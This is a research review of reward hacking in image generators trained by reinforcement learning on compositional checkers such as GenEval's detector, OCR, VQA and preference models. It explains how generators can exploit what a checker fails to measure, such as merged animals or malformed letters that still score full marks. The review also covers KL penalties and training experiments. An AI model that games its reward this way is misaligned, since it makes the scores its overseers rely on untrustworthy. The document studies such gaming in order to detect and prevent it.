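# Reward-Hacking Behaviors in Image Generators Tuned for Compositional Accuracy

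## How image generators are trained on compositional rewards

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. The generators that researchers can download and retrain are good at surfaces, lighting and style, but less reliable about what the picture contains. They may draw three or five giraffes when the prompt specifies four, or put a bench to the right of a bear when it should be on the left. A compositional prompt specifies details such as the objects in the picture, their number, colors and positions, or the words on a sign. Such prompts are convenient for research because a program can check whether the picture matches them.

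Researchers use that check to train the generator further by reinforcement learning. The generator produces images, an automatic checker gives each one a score called the reward, and training shifts the generator toward images with higher rewards. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to raise one generator's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses templated compositional prompts and scores the resulting images with an object detector. Much of the later work starts from their method. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of research that developed around it from mid-2025.

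The reward only approximates what researchers want, which is an image that a person would accept as a good picture of what the prompt asked for. No program computes that. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the images get worse by that standard. An exploit is a specific, recurring image feature that earns reward without the intended improvement, such as a duplicated limb that the checker does not penalize.

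### The generators

Three base models (generators before any reward training) recur in the studies. Two of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) from Stability AI and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, are flow-matching models, which make images by denoising. In their original training, the developers blend real images with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise, called the seed, and follows that direction in reverse, removing the noise over a few dozen steps.

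Janus-Pro, from DeepSeek, works more like a language model. It represents an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it.

These models start with different levels of compositional accuracy. On GenEval, Liu and colleagues list 0.63 for SD3.5-M, 0.66 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.80 for the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. SD3.5-M gets the count right in half of the counting prompts and the position right in about a quarter of the position prompts, so it has a lot of room to improve. When two studies find different exploits, the difference may come from the generator as well as the reward.

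### One training step

Flow-GRPO adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. Its central idea is to compare several attempts at the same prompt with one another. The prompt might be "a photo of four giraffes", one of the examples Liu and colleagues use to illustrate their results.

First the generator makes a group of images, 24 of them in Flow-GRPO. The images have to differ so that they can be compared, but a flow-matching model's usual sampler is deterministic once the seed is fixed. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step and corrects the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Janus-Pro does not need this because it already generates images by drawing tokens at random. Flow-GRPO also cuts denoising from 40 steps to 10 during training to save computing time. As a result, the checker scores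 rougher images than the finished model will produce, with drifting colors and blurred detail, but the ranking within a group is still informative enough to learn from.

Next, the checker scores each image. The invented example below uses a group of only four images to keep the arithmetic short. In this example, the reward is 1 for the right count and falls in proportion to the miscount.

| Image | Reward | Advantage |
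|---|---|---|
| Four well-formed giraffes | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Four giraffe heads, two of them on one body | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Three well-formed giraffes | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Two well-formed giraffes | 0.50 | −1.51 |

The last column holds the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an image did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of image $i$ and $G$ is the group size. The four rewards have a mean of 0.8125 and a standard deviation of about 0.207, so the first image gets (1.00 − 0.8125) / 0.207, or about +0.90.

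Training then adjusts the generator to make the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage more probable and those behind images with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any step's probability by more than a small fraction in one update. Because the checker scores only the finished image, every denoising step of that image receives the same advantage, whether it placed the objects or drew the background. The process repeats with other prompts, typically for hundreds or thousands of training steps.

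The problem starts in the second row of the table, where the image with the shared body gets the same push as the good one. The image with three well-formed giraffes gets a push downward. One such tie does little harm. But if the generator reaches four detections more easily by merging animals than by drawing four separate ones, merged animals will appear more often among the high-scoring images, and each update will make them more common.

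Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem because it magnifies small differences in reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train on such rewards without hacking, notes that checkers often give similar images nearly identical scores. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, namely +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01, which may only be noise in the checker, then affects the update as much as a missing object does. In the study's runs, leaving out the division reduced hacking but did not end it.

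### The checkers

He and colleagues divide rewards into two types by where they fail. A rule-based reward, such as object detection or text reading, measures only a few attributes. A model-based reward comes from a network trained on human judgments and is accurate only for images similar to those in its training data. For compositional training, splitting these types further into four families is useful.

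A detector reward is based on the boxes and labels that an object detector produces for an image. In the GenEval pipeline, the detector locates the objects, the program works out their colors and relative positions, and fixed rules compute a score. Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from GenEval's templates, removed those that matched the test set, and weighted the mix toward position and counting, where SD3.5-M was weak. Grounding DINO, another common detector, looks for whatever objects a piece of text names. Because both detectors supply only boxes and labels, a malformed giraffe can receive the same reward as a well-drawn one.

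An optical character recognition (OCR) reward applies to prompts that ask for writing, such as a sign with a given phrase on it. A program transcribes any text in the image. The more character edits it takes to turn the transcript into the requested text, the lower the reward. The rest of the picture doesn't affect the calculation, so a sign in a gray blur can earn the same reward as one in a detailed street.

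A VQA (visual question answering) reward comes from a vision-language model, which takes both an image and text as input. The model receives the image with a question about whether it matches the prompt, and the reward is often the probability that the model assigns to answering "yes". Some versions split the prompt into several smaller questions, and others have the model output a score directly. VQA rewards can handle prompts for which nobody has written a rule, such as "a wooden table and a fabric hat", where materials matter and a bounding box around the table gives little information about them. ORM (outcome reward model), a VQA checker that recurs below, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

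A preference reward comes from a model trained on human choices between images. The two most common, HPS and PickScore, both start from CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space. They fine-tune CLIP so that its scores predict which image people picked. ImageReward fine-tunes a different network in a similar way. These scores reflect everything that influenced people's choices, including color, sharpness and general appeal as well as fidelity to the prompt.

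That mixture is why researchers often add a preference reward to one of the others. The preference reward is meant to account for how the picture looks, which a detector or OCR reward does not measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe T2I-R1, which combines HPS, Grounding DINO, a VQA model and ORM in a single reward. In their own experiments, combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier but only partly prevented the hacking. Mixing rewards can also slow learning. When He and colleagues trained on a sum of 80% OCR reward, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, the generator's text rendering improved noticeably more slowly than with the OCR reward alone. A sum can also rise while one of its terms falls, so a generator can still sacrifice looks for legibility if doing so raises the total reward.

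### What counts as reward hacking

The loose definition above does not specify what the fall is measured against, and two formal definitions differ on this point. In both, $J(\pi, R)$ is the average reward $R$ that a policy $\pi$ receives. For an image generator, the policy is the generator, and $J$ is the average score of the images it makes.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable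 only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. No detector or text reader comes close to matching the true reward's ranking, so every checker described above is hackable in this sense. That is a good reason for caution, but the definition does not distinguish a training run that went wrong from one that went well.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a threshold instead, and He and colleagues adopt it for image generators. With $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, $R$ for the true reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the proxy is hackable if

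$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R}).$$

Hacking means that the generator that scores highest on the checker is worse, by the true reward, than the generator was before training. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy and true reward to correlate positively over the base model's outputs, a condition that He and colleagues leave out. Without it, training on a reward that favors bad pictures would count as hacking, even though nobody would consider such a reward a proxy. When the condition holds, the base model's usual images with the right number of detected giraffes are better on the whole, but hacking occurs as training moves the generator toward images the base model seldom made, where the correlation breaks down.

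The definition distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary failures and benchmark errors. If a trained generator draws five giraffes and gets a low reward, it has failed and the checker has worked as intended. If the detector overlooks a giraffe half hidden behind a tree, or counts a reflection as a fifth giraffe, the benchmark has made an error. Such errors exist whether or not anyone trains on the score. They become part of reward hacking only when training makes the generator produce more images whose scores they inflate. A study must therefore compare the generator before and after training to show that hacking occurred. A test in which a checker scores a flawed image as highly as a sound one shows what training could exploit, but not whether it does.

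The definition is hard to apply to images because nobody can compute the true reward. Researchers instead use held-out metrics, which are scores they calculate on the images but keep out of training. Liu and colleagues used four, including an aesthetic score and DeQA, which rates distortions and damaged texture, and ran them on a separate set of varied prompts. These metrics are also imperfect proxies, and some are preference models similar to those used as rewards. A fall in several of them at once is decent evidence of hacking, but a stable score is weaker evidence that there is none, since the metric may miss the same flaws as the checker.

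The other difficulty is that both definitions average a reward over single images, and such an average cannot show when different seeds have begun to give nearly the same picture. Each image may be fine by itself, so detecting the loss of diversity takes a set of images. Liu and colleagues count this loss as reward hacking, which is sensible, since a user who asks for four pictures wants four different ones.

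### The KL penalty

The usual defense against reward hacking is to penalize the generator for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a coefficient β. Training then maximizes the average reward minus this penalty. In Flow-GRPO, the divergence takes little compute to calculate because at each denoising step it reduces to the squared difference between the directions that the trained and base models predict, times a factor that depends on the noise level.

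The best possible outcome under this penalty has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one image to another must bring no gain, so the reward of an image minus β times the logarithm of how much more probable it has become (plus a constant) must come out the same for every image. Solving for the probability gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

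The optimal generator produces each image with probability proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(r/β), where r is the image's reward. The normalizing constant cancels when two images are compared, so the ratio of their probabilities is their ratio under the base model times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If the base model produces two images equally often and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85, then at β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and the first image ends up 7.4 times as likely as the second. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 10 and the first image is about 22,000 times as likely, so a difference of 0.10 in the checker's score practically eliminates the second image. This happens even if the first image is the one with the merged giraffes.

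If the base model produces the higher-scoring image 1,000 times less often than the other, that image is still about 135 times rarer after training at β = 0.05, but 22 times more common at β = 0.01. A strong penalty thus suppresses exploits that the base model rarely produces, while a weak one allows them even when they raise the score only modestly. The penalty does much less against exploits that the base model already produces often, because it measures only how unusual an image is, not how good it is. If the base model draws merged animals about as often as separate ones, the checker's score alone determines which the trained model favors.

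Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for the detector and OCR rewards and to 0.01 for PickScore. These values cannot be used directly in the formula, because Flow-GRPO trains on normalized advantages rather than raw rewards and applies the penalty at each denoising step. A finite training run also does not reach the optimum. The formula therefore indicates only the direction of the effect, which matches their results. Without the penalty, image quality fell in the detector and OCR runs, and variety collapsed in the PickScore run.

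Laidlaw and colleagues give some theoretical support for penalties of this kind. They prove that the true reward improves by at least the gain in the proxy minus a term that grows with the distance from the base model. A proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a smaller penalty. However, their bound measures distance with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes very unusual outputs far more steeply than KL does. They tested both penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL and chi-squared settings raised it to 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is within the spread between runs.

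The penalty also discourages improvements that the developers want. If the base model seldom draws four giraffes, an image of four good giraffes is unusual too, and the penalty applies to it just as it would to an artifact. He et al. object to the penalty mainly for this reason, since training is meant to surpass the base model. Their alternative penalizes only the images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models, initially about a tenth of each batch. It also periodically replaces the base model as the reference with a recent copy of the generator in training.

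## What the rewards fail to measure, tested without training

How much reward hacking a KL penalty has to prevent depends on what the checker doesn't measure. Researchers can learn a good deal about these gaps without training a generator. They can work out from the public scoring rules which changes to an image leave its score unchanged, and they can run a checker on images whose flaws people have already marked.

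### What the formulas count

For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues compare the number of objects that the detector finds, $N_{\text{gen}}$, with the number in the prompt, $N_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

If the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes", an image with three or five giraffes scores 0.75. An image with eight scores 0, the same as an image with none, and nine would score −0.25 because the formula as printed has no floor. One extra giraffe lowers the score by 0.25, but one extra train lowers it by 0.5 if the prompt asks for two trains. This difference matters less during training, because dividing by the spread of rewards within a group cancels constant factors.

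The count is the only property of the image that the formula uses, so a giraffe with six legs adds 1 to the count, as a normal giraffe does.

For position and color prompts, the reward has two parts. An image gets the first part if the object count is right, and the second if the position or color is also right. An image of a laptop next to a ball therefore gets part of the reward even if the prompt was for a laptop below a ball.

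*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes how the program decides these cases. For position, the program compares the centers of the two bounding boxes and requires a minimum distance between them, so "below" means lower in the frame. For color, it crops the picture to the object, replaces everything outside the object's outline with solid gray, and uses CLIP to pick the color name that fits best. The background should therefore have no influence on the color score.

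The OCR reward depends on $N_e$, the smallest number of character edits that turns the transcript into the requested text, and on the length of that text:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

If the prompt asks for "speed" on a car door and the image shows "sped", the reward is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A one-character error lowers the reward less in a longer phrase. A sign that reads "exit 13 closed" instead of "exit 12 closed" has one wrong character out of 14 and gets a reward of 0.93, although it names the wrong exit.

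None of these rules measures the picture's style, the scene around the objects, or whether the objects are physically possible. Unrequested objects don't lower the reward as long as they belong to another category, so a refrigerator could appear beside the four giraffes without penalty. The OCR formula also doesn't include the size of the letters.

Some of these properties still affect the score indirectly. Large, upright letters are easier to transcribe than small, tilted ones. GenEval's detector was trained on photographs, and Ghosh and colleagues found it less accurate on simple artistic renderings such as clip art, so style can affect a detector reward. But these effects depend on how easily a program can process an image, which only sometimes matches how good the image is.

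### Extra objects and repeated words

As Ghosh and colleagues describe GenEval, it checks the exact number of objects only for counting prompts. Prompts for one or two objects require only that the objects be present, so a generator can add extra copies without lowering its score. For example, an image of a wine glass and three bears gets full marks for the prompt "a photo of a wine glass and a bear."

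The published descriptions of scoring for position and color prompts do not quite agree. Liu and colleagues give credit only "if the object count is correct", which would rule out the extra bears. But they also say they use GenEval's official pipeline, and the GenEval paper describes only checking that the objects are present before testing position or color. So "correct" could mean exactly one bear or at least one.

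Liu and colleagues mixed position, counting, two-color, single-color and two-object prompts in the ratio 7:5:3:1:1, so counting prompts make up 5 of every 17, or 29%. If presence is enough for the other 71%, duplicates carry no penalty there. They could even raise the reward a little, since each extra copy gives the detector another chance to find the object.

The detector's confidence threshold creates a smaller gap within the counting prompts. The detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and GenEval normally keeps boxes above 0.3. For counting prompts, Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 because the detector put too many low-confidence boxes on groups of similar objects. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and one is detected at only 0.8, perhaps because a tree hides its legs, the image loses a quarter of its reward even though the number is right. An image with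 four sharp giraffes loses nothing for a vague fifth one on the horizon, also detected at 0.8. The higher threshold therefore favors pictures in which the requested animals stand apart and in full view.

The reward for repeated words also depends on how the program compares the transcript with the target. The OCR formula uses the whole transcript, so if a sign shows "speed" twice and the program reads both, the transcript has at least five characters too many and the reward is 0. A program that accepted the target anywhere in the transcript would give the same sign full marks. A generator could then benefit from repeating a word, because only one copy would need to be legible. This choice is easy to make in code and does not appear in the formula, so two training runs described by the same formula may leave different exploits open.

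*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards for text in images, treats repetition as something a reward must handle explicitly. Its score pairs words in the image with words in the prompt, in any order, and subtracts a penalty for each unpaired word. The paper gives repeated text as one reason for this penalty.

### Clean and flawed images for the same prompt

A six-legged giraffe can get full marks under these formulas, but they don't show how often it does, since a badly malformed animal may also cause detection errors that lower its score. To test this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt. Human judges considered one image in each pair free of structural artifacts and the other not. The researchers then recorded which image each of nine rewards scored higher.

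| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM (VQA) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language model that outputs scores) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
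| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Accuracy counts a tie as half right, so random guessing would give 0.5. Counting ties this way gives Grounding DINO and HPS similar accuracies, 0.58 and 0.53, although they fail in different ways. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of the 202 pairs. It scored the clean image higher in 46 of the other 59, so its scores do carry some information about artifacts, but only in the minority of cases where the flaw changes what it detects. HPS produced no ties. It scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the flawed image higher in 94, and tossing a fair coin 202 times would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

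Two of the image-quality models did worse than chance. The aesthetic model rated the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, and MANIQA did so in 122. Random guessing would produce a split as large as the aesthetic model's about one time in fifty, and one as large as MANIQA's less often. Hong and colleagues do not explain this result. The flawed images may have tended to have richer color or more detail, which these models reward.

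Hong and colleagues print four pairs of clean and flawed images as illustrations. For "a wooden table and a fabric hat", Grounding DINO and ORM give both images 1.0, while HPS scores the flawed one slightly higher, at 0.2893 against 0.2878. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", Grounding DINO gives both images 0.9, but ORM gives the clean image 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0. For a bird above a pair of scissors, Grounding DINO gives both images full marks and ORM gives both 0, so the two checkers produce opposite results on whether the prompt has been met, and neither penalizes the artifact. HPS scores the flawed image higher in all four printed pairs, and in 94 of the 202 pairs in the whole set.

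Images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so the reward doesn't change their relative frequency. If one in ten of the base model's four-giraffe images has merged bodies, and the reward scores these the same as four-giraffe images with separate bodies, the share among four-giraffe images stays at one in ten, however long training lasts.

The share of merged bodies among all images can still rise. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base model produces four detections in 20% of its images, and 30% of those have merged bodies, since crowding giraffes together is one way to get to four. Among the other 80% of images, only 10% have merged bodies. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. If training brings the generator to four detections in 95% of images and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.29. The rate roughly doubles even though merged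 and clean giraffes with the same count receive the same reward. Because they tie, the reward also does nothing to discourage merging.

The paired test also bears on two common safeguards, the first of which is adding a preference reward to a detector reward. When Grounding DINO scores two images equally, the sum ranks them by HPS alone, and over the whole set HPS's accuracy on artifacts is close to chance. Adding HPS should therefore do little to reduce artifacts, even if it improves the colors.

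The other safeguard is the held-out metric. Liu and colleagues looked for reward hacking with four of these, the aesthetic score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, all of which are in the table. The best of them, ImageReward, scores the clean image higher about two times in three, and the aesthetic score rates the flawed one higher more often than not. Stable values on these metrics are therefore reasonable evidence that a generator's images have not become blurry or dull, but poor evidence that limbs and rackets are intact.

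ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy, is a vision-language model that answers a question about artifacts. They tuned the question's wording on labeled images and chose the final version by its score on those images. They describe the tuning set as roughly 200 images with and without artifacts and the test set as 202 pairs, but neither the paper nor its supplement describes a split between the two. If the sets overlap, ArtifactReward's 0.80 is partly a measure of fit. The inflation may be modest, because only a few sentences of instruction were open to tuning and the result is generic (it mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors). Still, the comparison with the other eight is not on equal terms, since nobody adjusted those to these images.

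The number of ties also depends on the choice of pairs. If both images in a pair contain the requested objects in the right places, a detector reward is almost guaranteed to tie. The 71% therefore describes Grounding DINO's behavior on the artifacts in these 202 pairs, and a set with more severe distortions might produce fewer ties.

### Letters that text readers misjudge

Text-recognition models wrongly give full scores to some badly formed letters and low scores to some text that people can read easily.

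*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an alternative to Flow-GRPO, gives an example of the second kind. The paper's trained generator produced a sign with correct but slanted wording. The OCR model misread it and scored it 0.50, which by the formula means that half the characters needed correcting. A generator trained with Flow-GRPO produced the same scene with larger, straighter text and scored 1.0.

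Unlike a tie, this error could train the generator to avoid slanted text. If the slanted sign and the straight one were in the same group, the slanted one would get the lower advantage. This would be undesirable because a sign seen at an angle is normal in a street photograph, and a user may even request one.

One printed example does not show how common the problem is, but Zhu and colleagues tested three OCR programs on generated images in which annotators had marked every malformed character. On well-formed English text, recall was 0.72 for PP-OCRv5, a widely used open-source program, 0.61 for GOT-OCR-2.0, and 0.58 for MonkeyOCR. All three did much better on Chinese, with recalls from 0.85 to 0.92. OCR programs can therefore miss a good part of the English text that a generator has rendered properly.

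Zhu and colleagues mainly tested for the opposite error. Each system had to report how many characters in an image were malformed, with missing or extra strokes or blurred shapes. An answer counted as correct if it fell within a tolerance of the annotators' count. For ten malformed characters, any answer from 7 to 14 was accepted. They summarize the results with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported cases that are right with the share of real cases found.

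| System | F1, English images | F1, Chinese images |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| GOT-OCR-2.0 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| MonkeyOCR | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| TextPecker (built on Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The zeros are not very surprising, because OCR programs are built to output letters and their makers had no reason to have them mark a letter as badly drawn. The low scores of the general vision-language models are more informative, because Zhu and colleagues gave those models explicit instructions for the task. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. TextPecker's scores come from a test set built in the same way as its training data. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator outside that data, the TextPecker version built on InternVL3-8B scored 0.752, and 0.571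 when the lettering was heavily stylized.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the rewards miss these flaws. The first is that text-recognition models use learned language patterns to fill in what the shapes leave unclear. If the second "e" in "speed" has lost its crossbar, the model is still likely to output "speed", since no other word fits. The reward is then 1.0, while a well-drawn "sped" gets 0.8. A person might well prefer the sign with "sped", or dislike both, but would probably not call the one with the malformed "e" perfect.

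The second reason is that OCR readers skip regions where their confidence is low. Zhu and colleagues argue that this also inflates the reward, which is true when the skipped region is smeared pseudo-text that would otherwise add wrong characters to the transcript. But when the requested phrase itself is too blurred to detect, skipping it shortens the transcript and lowers the reward. The OCR reward still fails to penalize a requested phrase that is damaged but guessable, or illegible scribble elsewhere in the picture.

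### GenEval's detector and human judges

When GenEval was new, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, nearly as often as two annotators agreed with each other (88%). Ghosh and colleagues measured this using 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images, 800 of them from two generators of the time and the rest retrieved from a web dataset. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same answer, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. The annotators also rated how realistic the objects looked, but GenEval does not score realism, so these figures measure agreement only on content.

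The agreement has since declined. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators. Three annotators judged each image, making 23,226 annotations in total, and the majority vote decided whether the image matched its prompt.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
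| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scores the oldest generator slightly too high and all the others too low, by as much as 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its detector also ranks the generators in the wrong order, placing Gemini below both BAGEL and Qwen-Image, while human annotators rank Gemini first. This reversal fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with human judgment of content as the true reward and two real generators as the policies.

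Kamath and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in what generators produce. The detector and CLIP have not changed since 2023, but generated images now include more of the overlaps and viewpoints that the rules handle badly. For example, in a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the suitcase stands between the table's legs, so its box largely overlaps the table's box and the position rule is likely to reject it. A suitcase drawn well below the table, with clear space between them, passes. Objects with holes can also fail the color test because the background shows through, and overlapping objects of one type can merge into a single box and fail the count.

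These errors make up a large part of the failures GenEval now reports. It rejects about 24.6% of Gemini's images, while people reject 6.9%. People must therefore accept at least 17.7 of those 24.6 points, so roughly 72% of the rejections are mistaken. *EPIC* (2026), a study of a method that steers generators without retraining them, includes a similar audit. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them, or 83.7%, to be correct. For single-color prompts, it judged 29 out of 41 correct. This is weaker evidence than the human study because the auditor was a model, but the two results are fairly close.

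When a model is trained on GenEval, a rise in its score can overstate the gain in accuracy, even when nothing about the images gets worse. FLUX.1-dev shows this most clearly. When Kamath and colleagues gave it prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail, its images scored 79.6% with the detector and 95.3% with people. Training from that point could raise the reward by about 20 points, but accuracy as judged by people by fewer than 5. The rest of the reward gain would have to come from making correct pictures easier for the detector to recognize. That is not reward hacking by itself, because a suitcase with clear space around it may be as good a picture as one between table legs.

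The study is less informative about wrong pictures that the detector accepts, which are the errors that matter most for reward hacking. Kamath and colleagues report net gaps, in which each mistaken acceptance cancels a mistaken rejection, so a gap of 17.7 points could include no mistaken acceptances or a fair number of them. The human scores also don't cover structural artifacts. Annotators answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, but it was meant to help them separate quality from content, and the analysis uses only their answers about content. *EPIC*'s audit looked only at rejected images, so it can't reveal mistaken acceptances or artifacts in accepted images either.

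VQA checkers agree better with people about content. On the harder prompts of GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues measured how often a checker scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into one question, reached 92.4%. Their own method, Soft-TIFA, combines separate answers about each object, attribute and relation, and reached 94.5%. They also found that VQAScore tends to agree less with people on images from generators released after its underlying vision-language model, while Soft-TIFA's agreement held steady.

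A high figure of this kind is compatible with ORM's 149 ties in the paired test. A checker can be very good at detecting whether a handbag is to the left of a toaster, yet give the same score when the handbag has melted into the table. Kamath and colleagues also do not attribute the decline they observed to reinforcement learning against the checker. Training on the score could move images away from the ones a checker handles well faster than ordinary progress in generators does.

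### From a blind spot to an exploit

Whether a generator learns to exploit something the reward fails to measure depends on which images it can produce and on whether the flawed ones receive a higher average reward than the alternatives. Tests on existing images cannot determine either. A flaw that the checker does not measure may also become rarer during training if it correlates with something the checker measures.

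PP-OCRv5, for example, scored zero at detecting malformed letters in English, yet training with it still made letters better formed. Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with PP-OCRv5 as the only source of reward, and the average share of characters without a structural flaw, as measured by TextPecker, rose from 67.2% to 97.6%. Well-formed letters are easier to read, so the reward favored them even though it had no term for their shape. Training with TextPecker's full reward instead brought the share to 98.8%, a difference of about one character in eighty. Merged giraffes may not follow the same pattern, because a detector may count two heads on one body as two animals.

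## One generator trained on four different rewards

Only a training run can show whether merged animals become more common. Hong and colleagues trained one generator four times and changed only the reward, so any difference between the trained models comes from the reward or from chance. They report a single result for each reward, so chance is hard to rule out for small differences.

### The runs

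Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, first the 1-billion-parameter version (1B) and then the 7-billion-parameter version (7B), on the prompts from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The set has 6,786 prompts without images, taken from an earlier study and from the training set of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of compositional prompts. Each run went through the set three times, which took about 3,000 training steps. Hong and colleagues do not report the strength of the KL penalty, β, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.01.

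One run used HPS, the preference reward, and another used Grounding DINO. Jiang and colleagues give rules for turning the detector's boxes into a reward, and Hong and colleagues appear to have adopted them. For a prompt without numbers or positions, the reward is the share of requested objects that the detector finds. For a prompt with numbers, it is the share of objects whose count is exactly right, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0, where Flow-GRPO's formula would give 0.75. For a prompt with a position, the reward is

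$$r = 0.6\,s + 0.4\,\frac{\text{objects detected}}{\text{objects requested}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the objects are far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. A cup below a tennis racket therefore still earns 0.4 when the prompt asks for it above.

The rule for objects in the right direction but too close together is less clear. Jiang and colleagues write that $s$ is then the overlap of the two boxes, which would reward a generator for merging the objects, but the code probably does something else. In the paired-image test, a clean picture of a handbag to the left of a toaster earned 0.9. That score requires $s$ to be 0.83, and two separate objects side by side could not overlap that much.

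A third run used ORM, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* to pick the best of several candidate images. They gave a vision-language model the image and its prompt, asked "Does this image accurately represent the prompt?", then fine-tuned the model on ranked images. They also wanted the score to reflect whether an image is reasonable in itself, but the question covers only how well the image matches the prompt. The last run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

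Hong and colleagues tracked eight metrics during training. HPS, PickScore, the aesthetic score and DeQA mainly measure how an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure whether it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward covers both. Each metric is held out in the runs that did not train on it.

### Scores during training

Training with Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward steadily raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Training with HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered Grounding DINO and ORM. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains. On the 7B model, training with Grounding DINO also raised ORM, which is some evidence that the images actually matched their prompts better.

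VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards, even though it measures much the same thing as ORM and agreed well with human annotators in Kamath and colleagues' test. Some of the gain in ORM may be specific to ORM. However, the published curves show only one prompt category for each metric, which for VQAScore is objects on the 1B model and counting on the 7B model.

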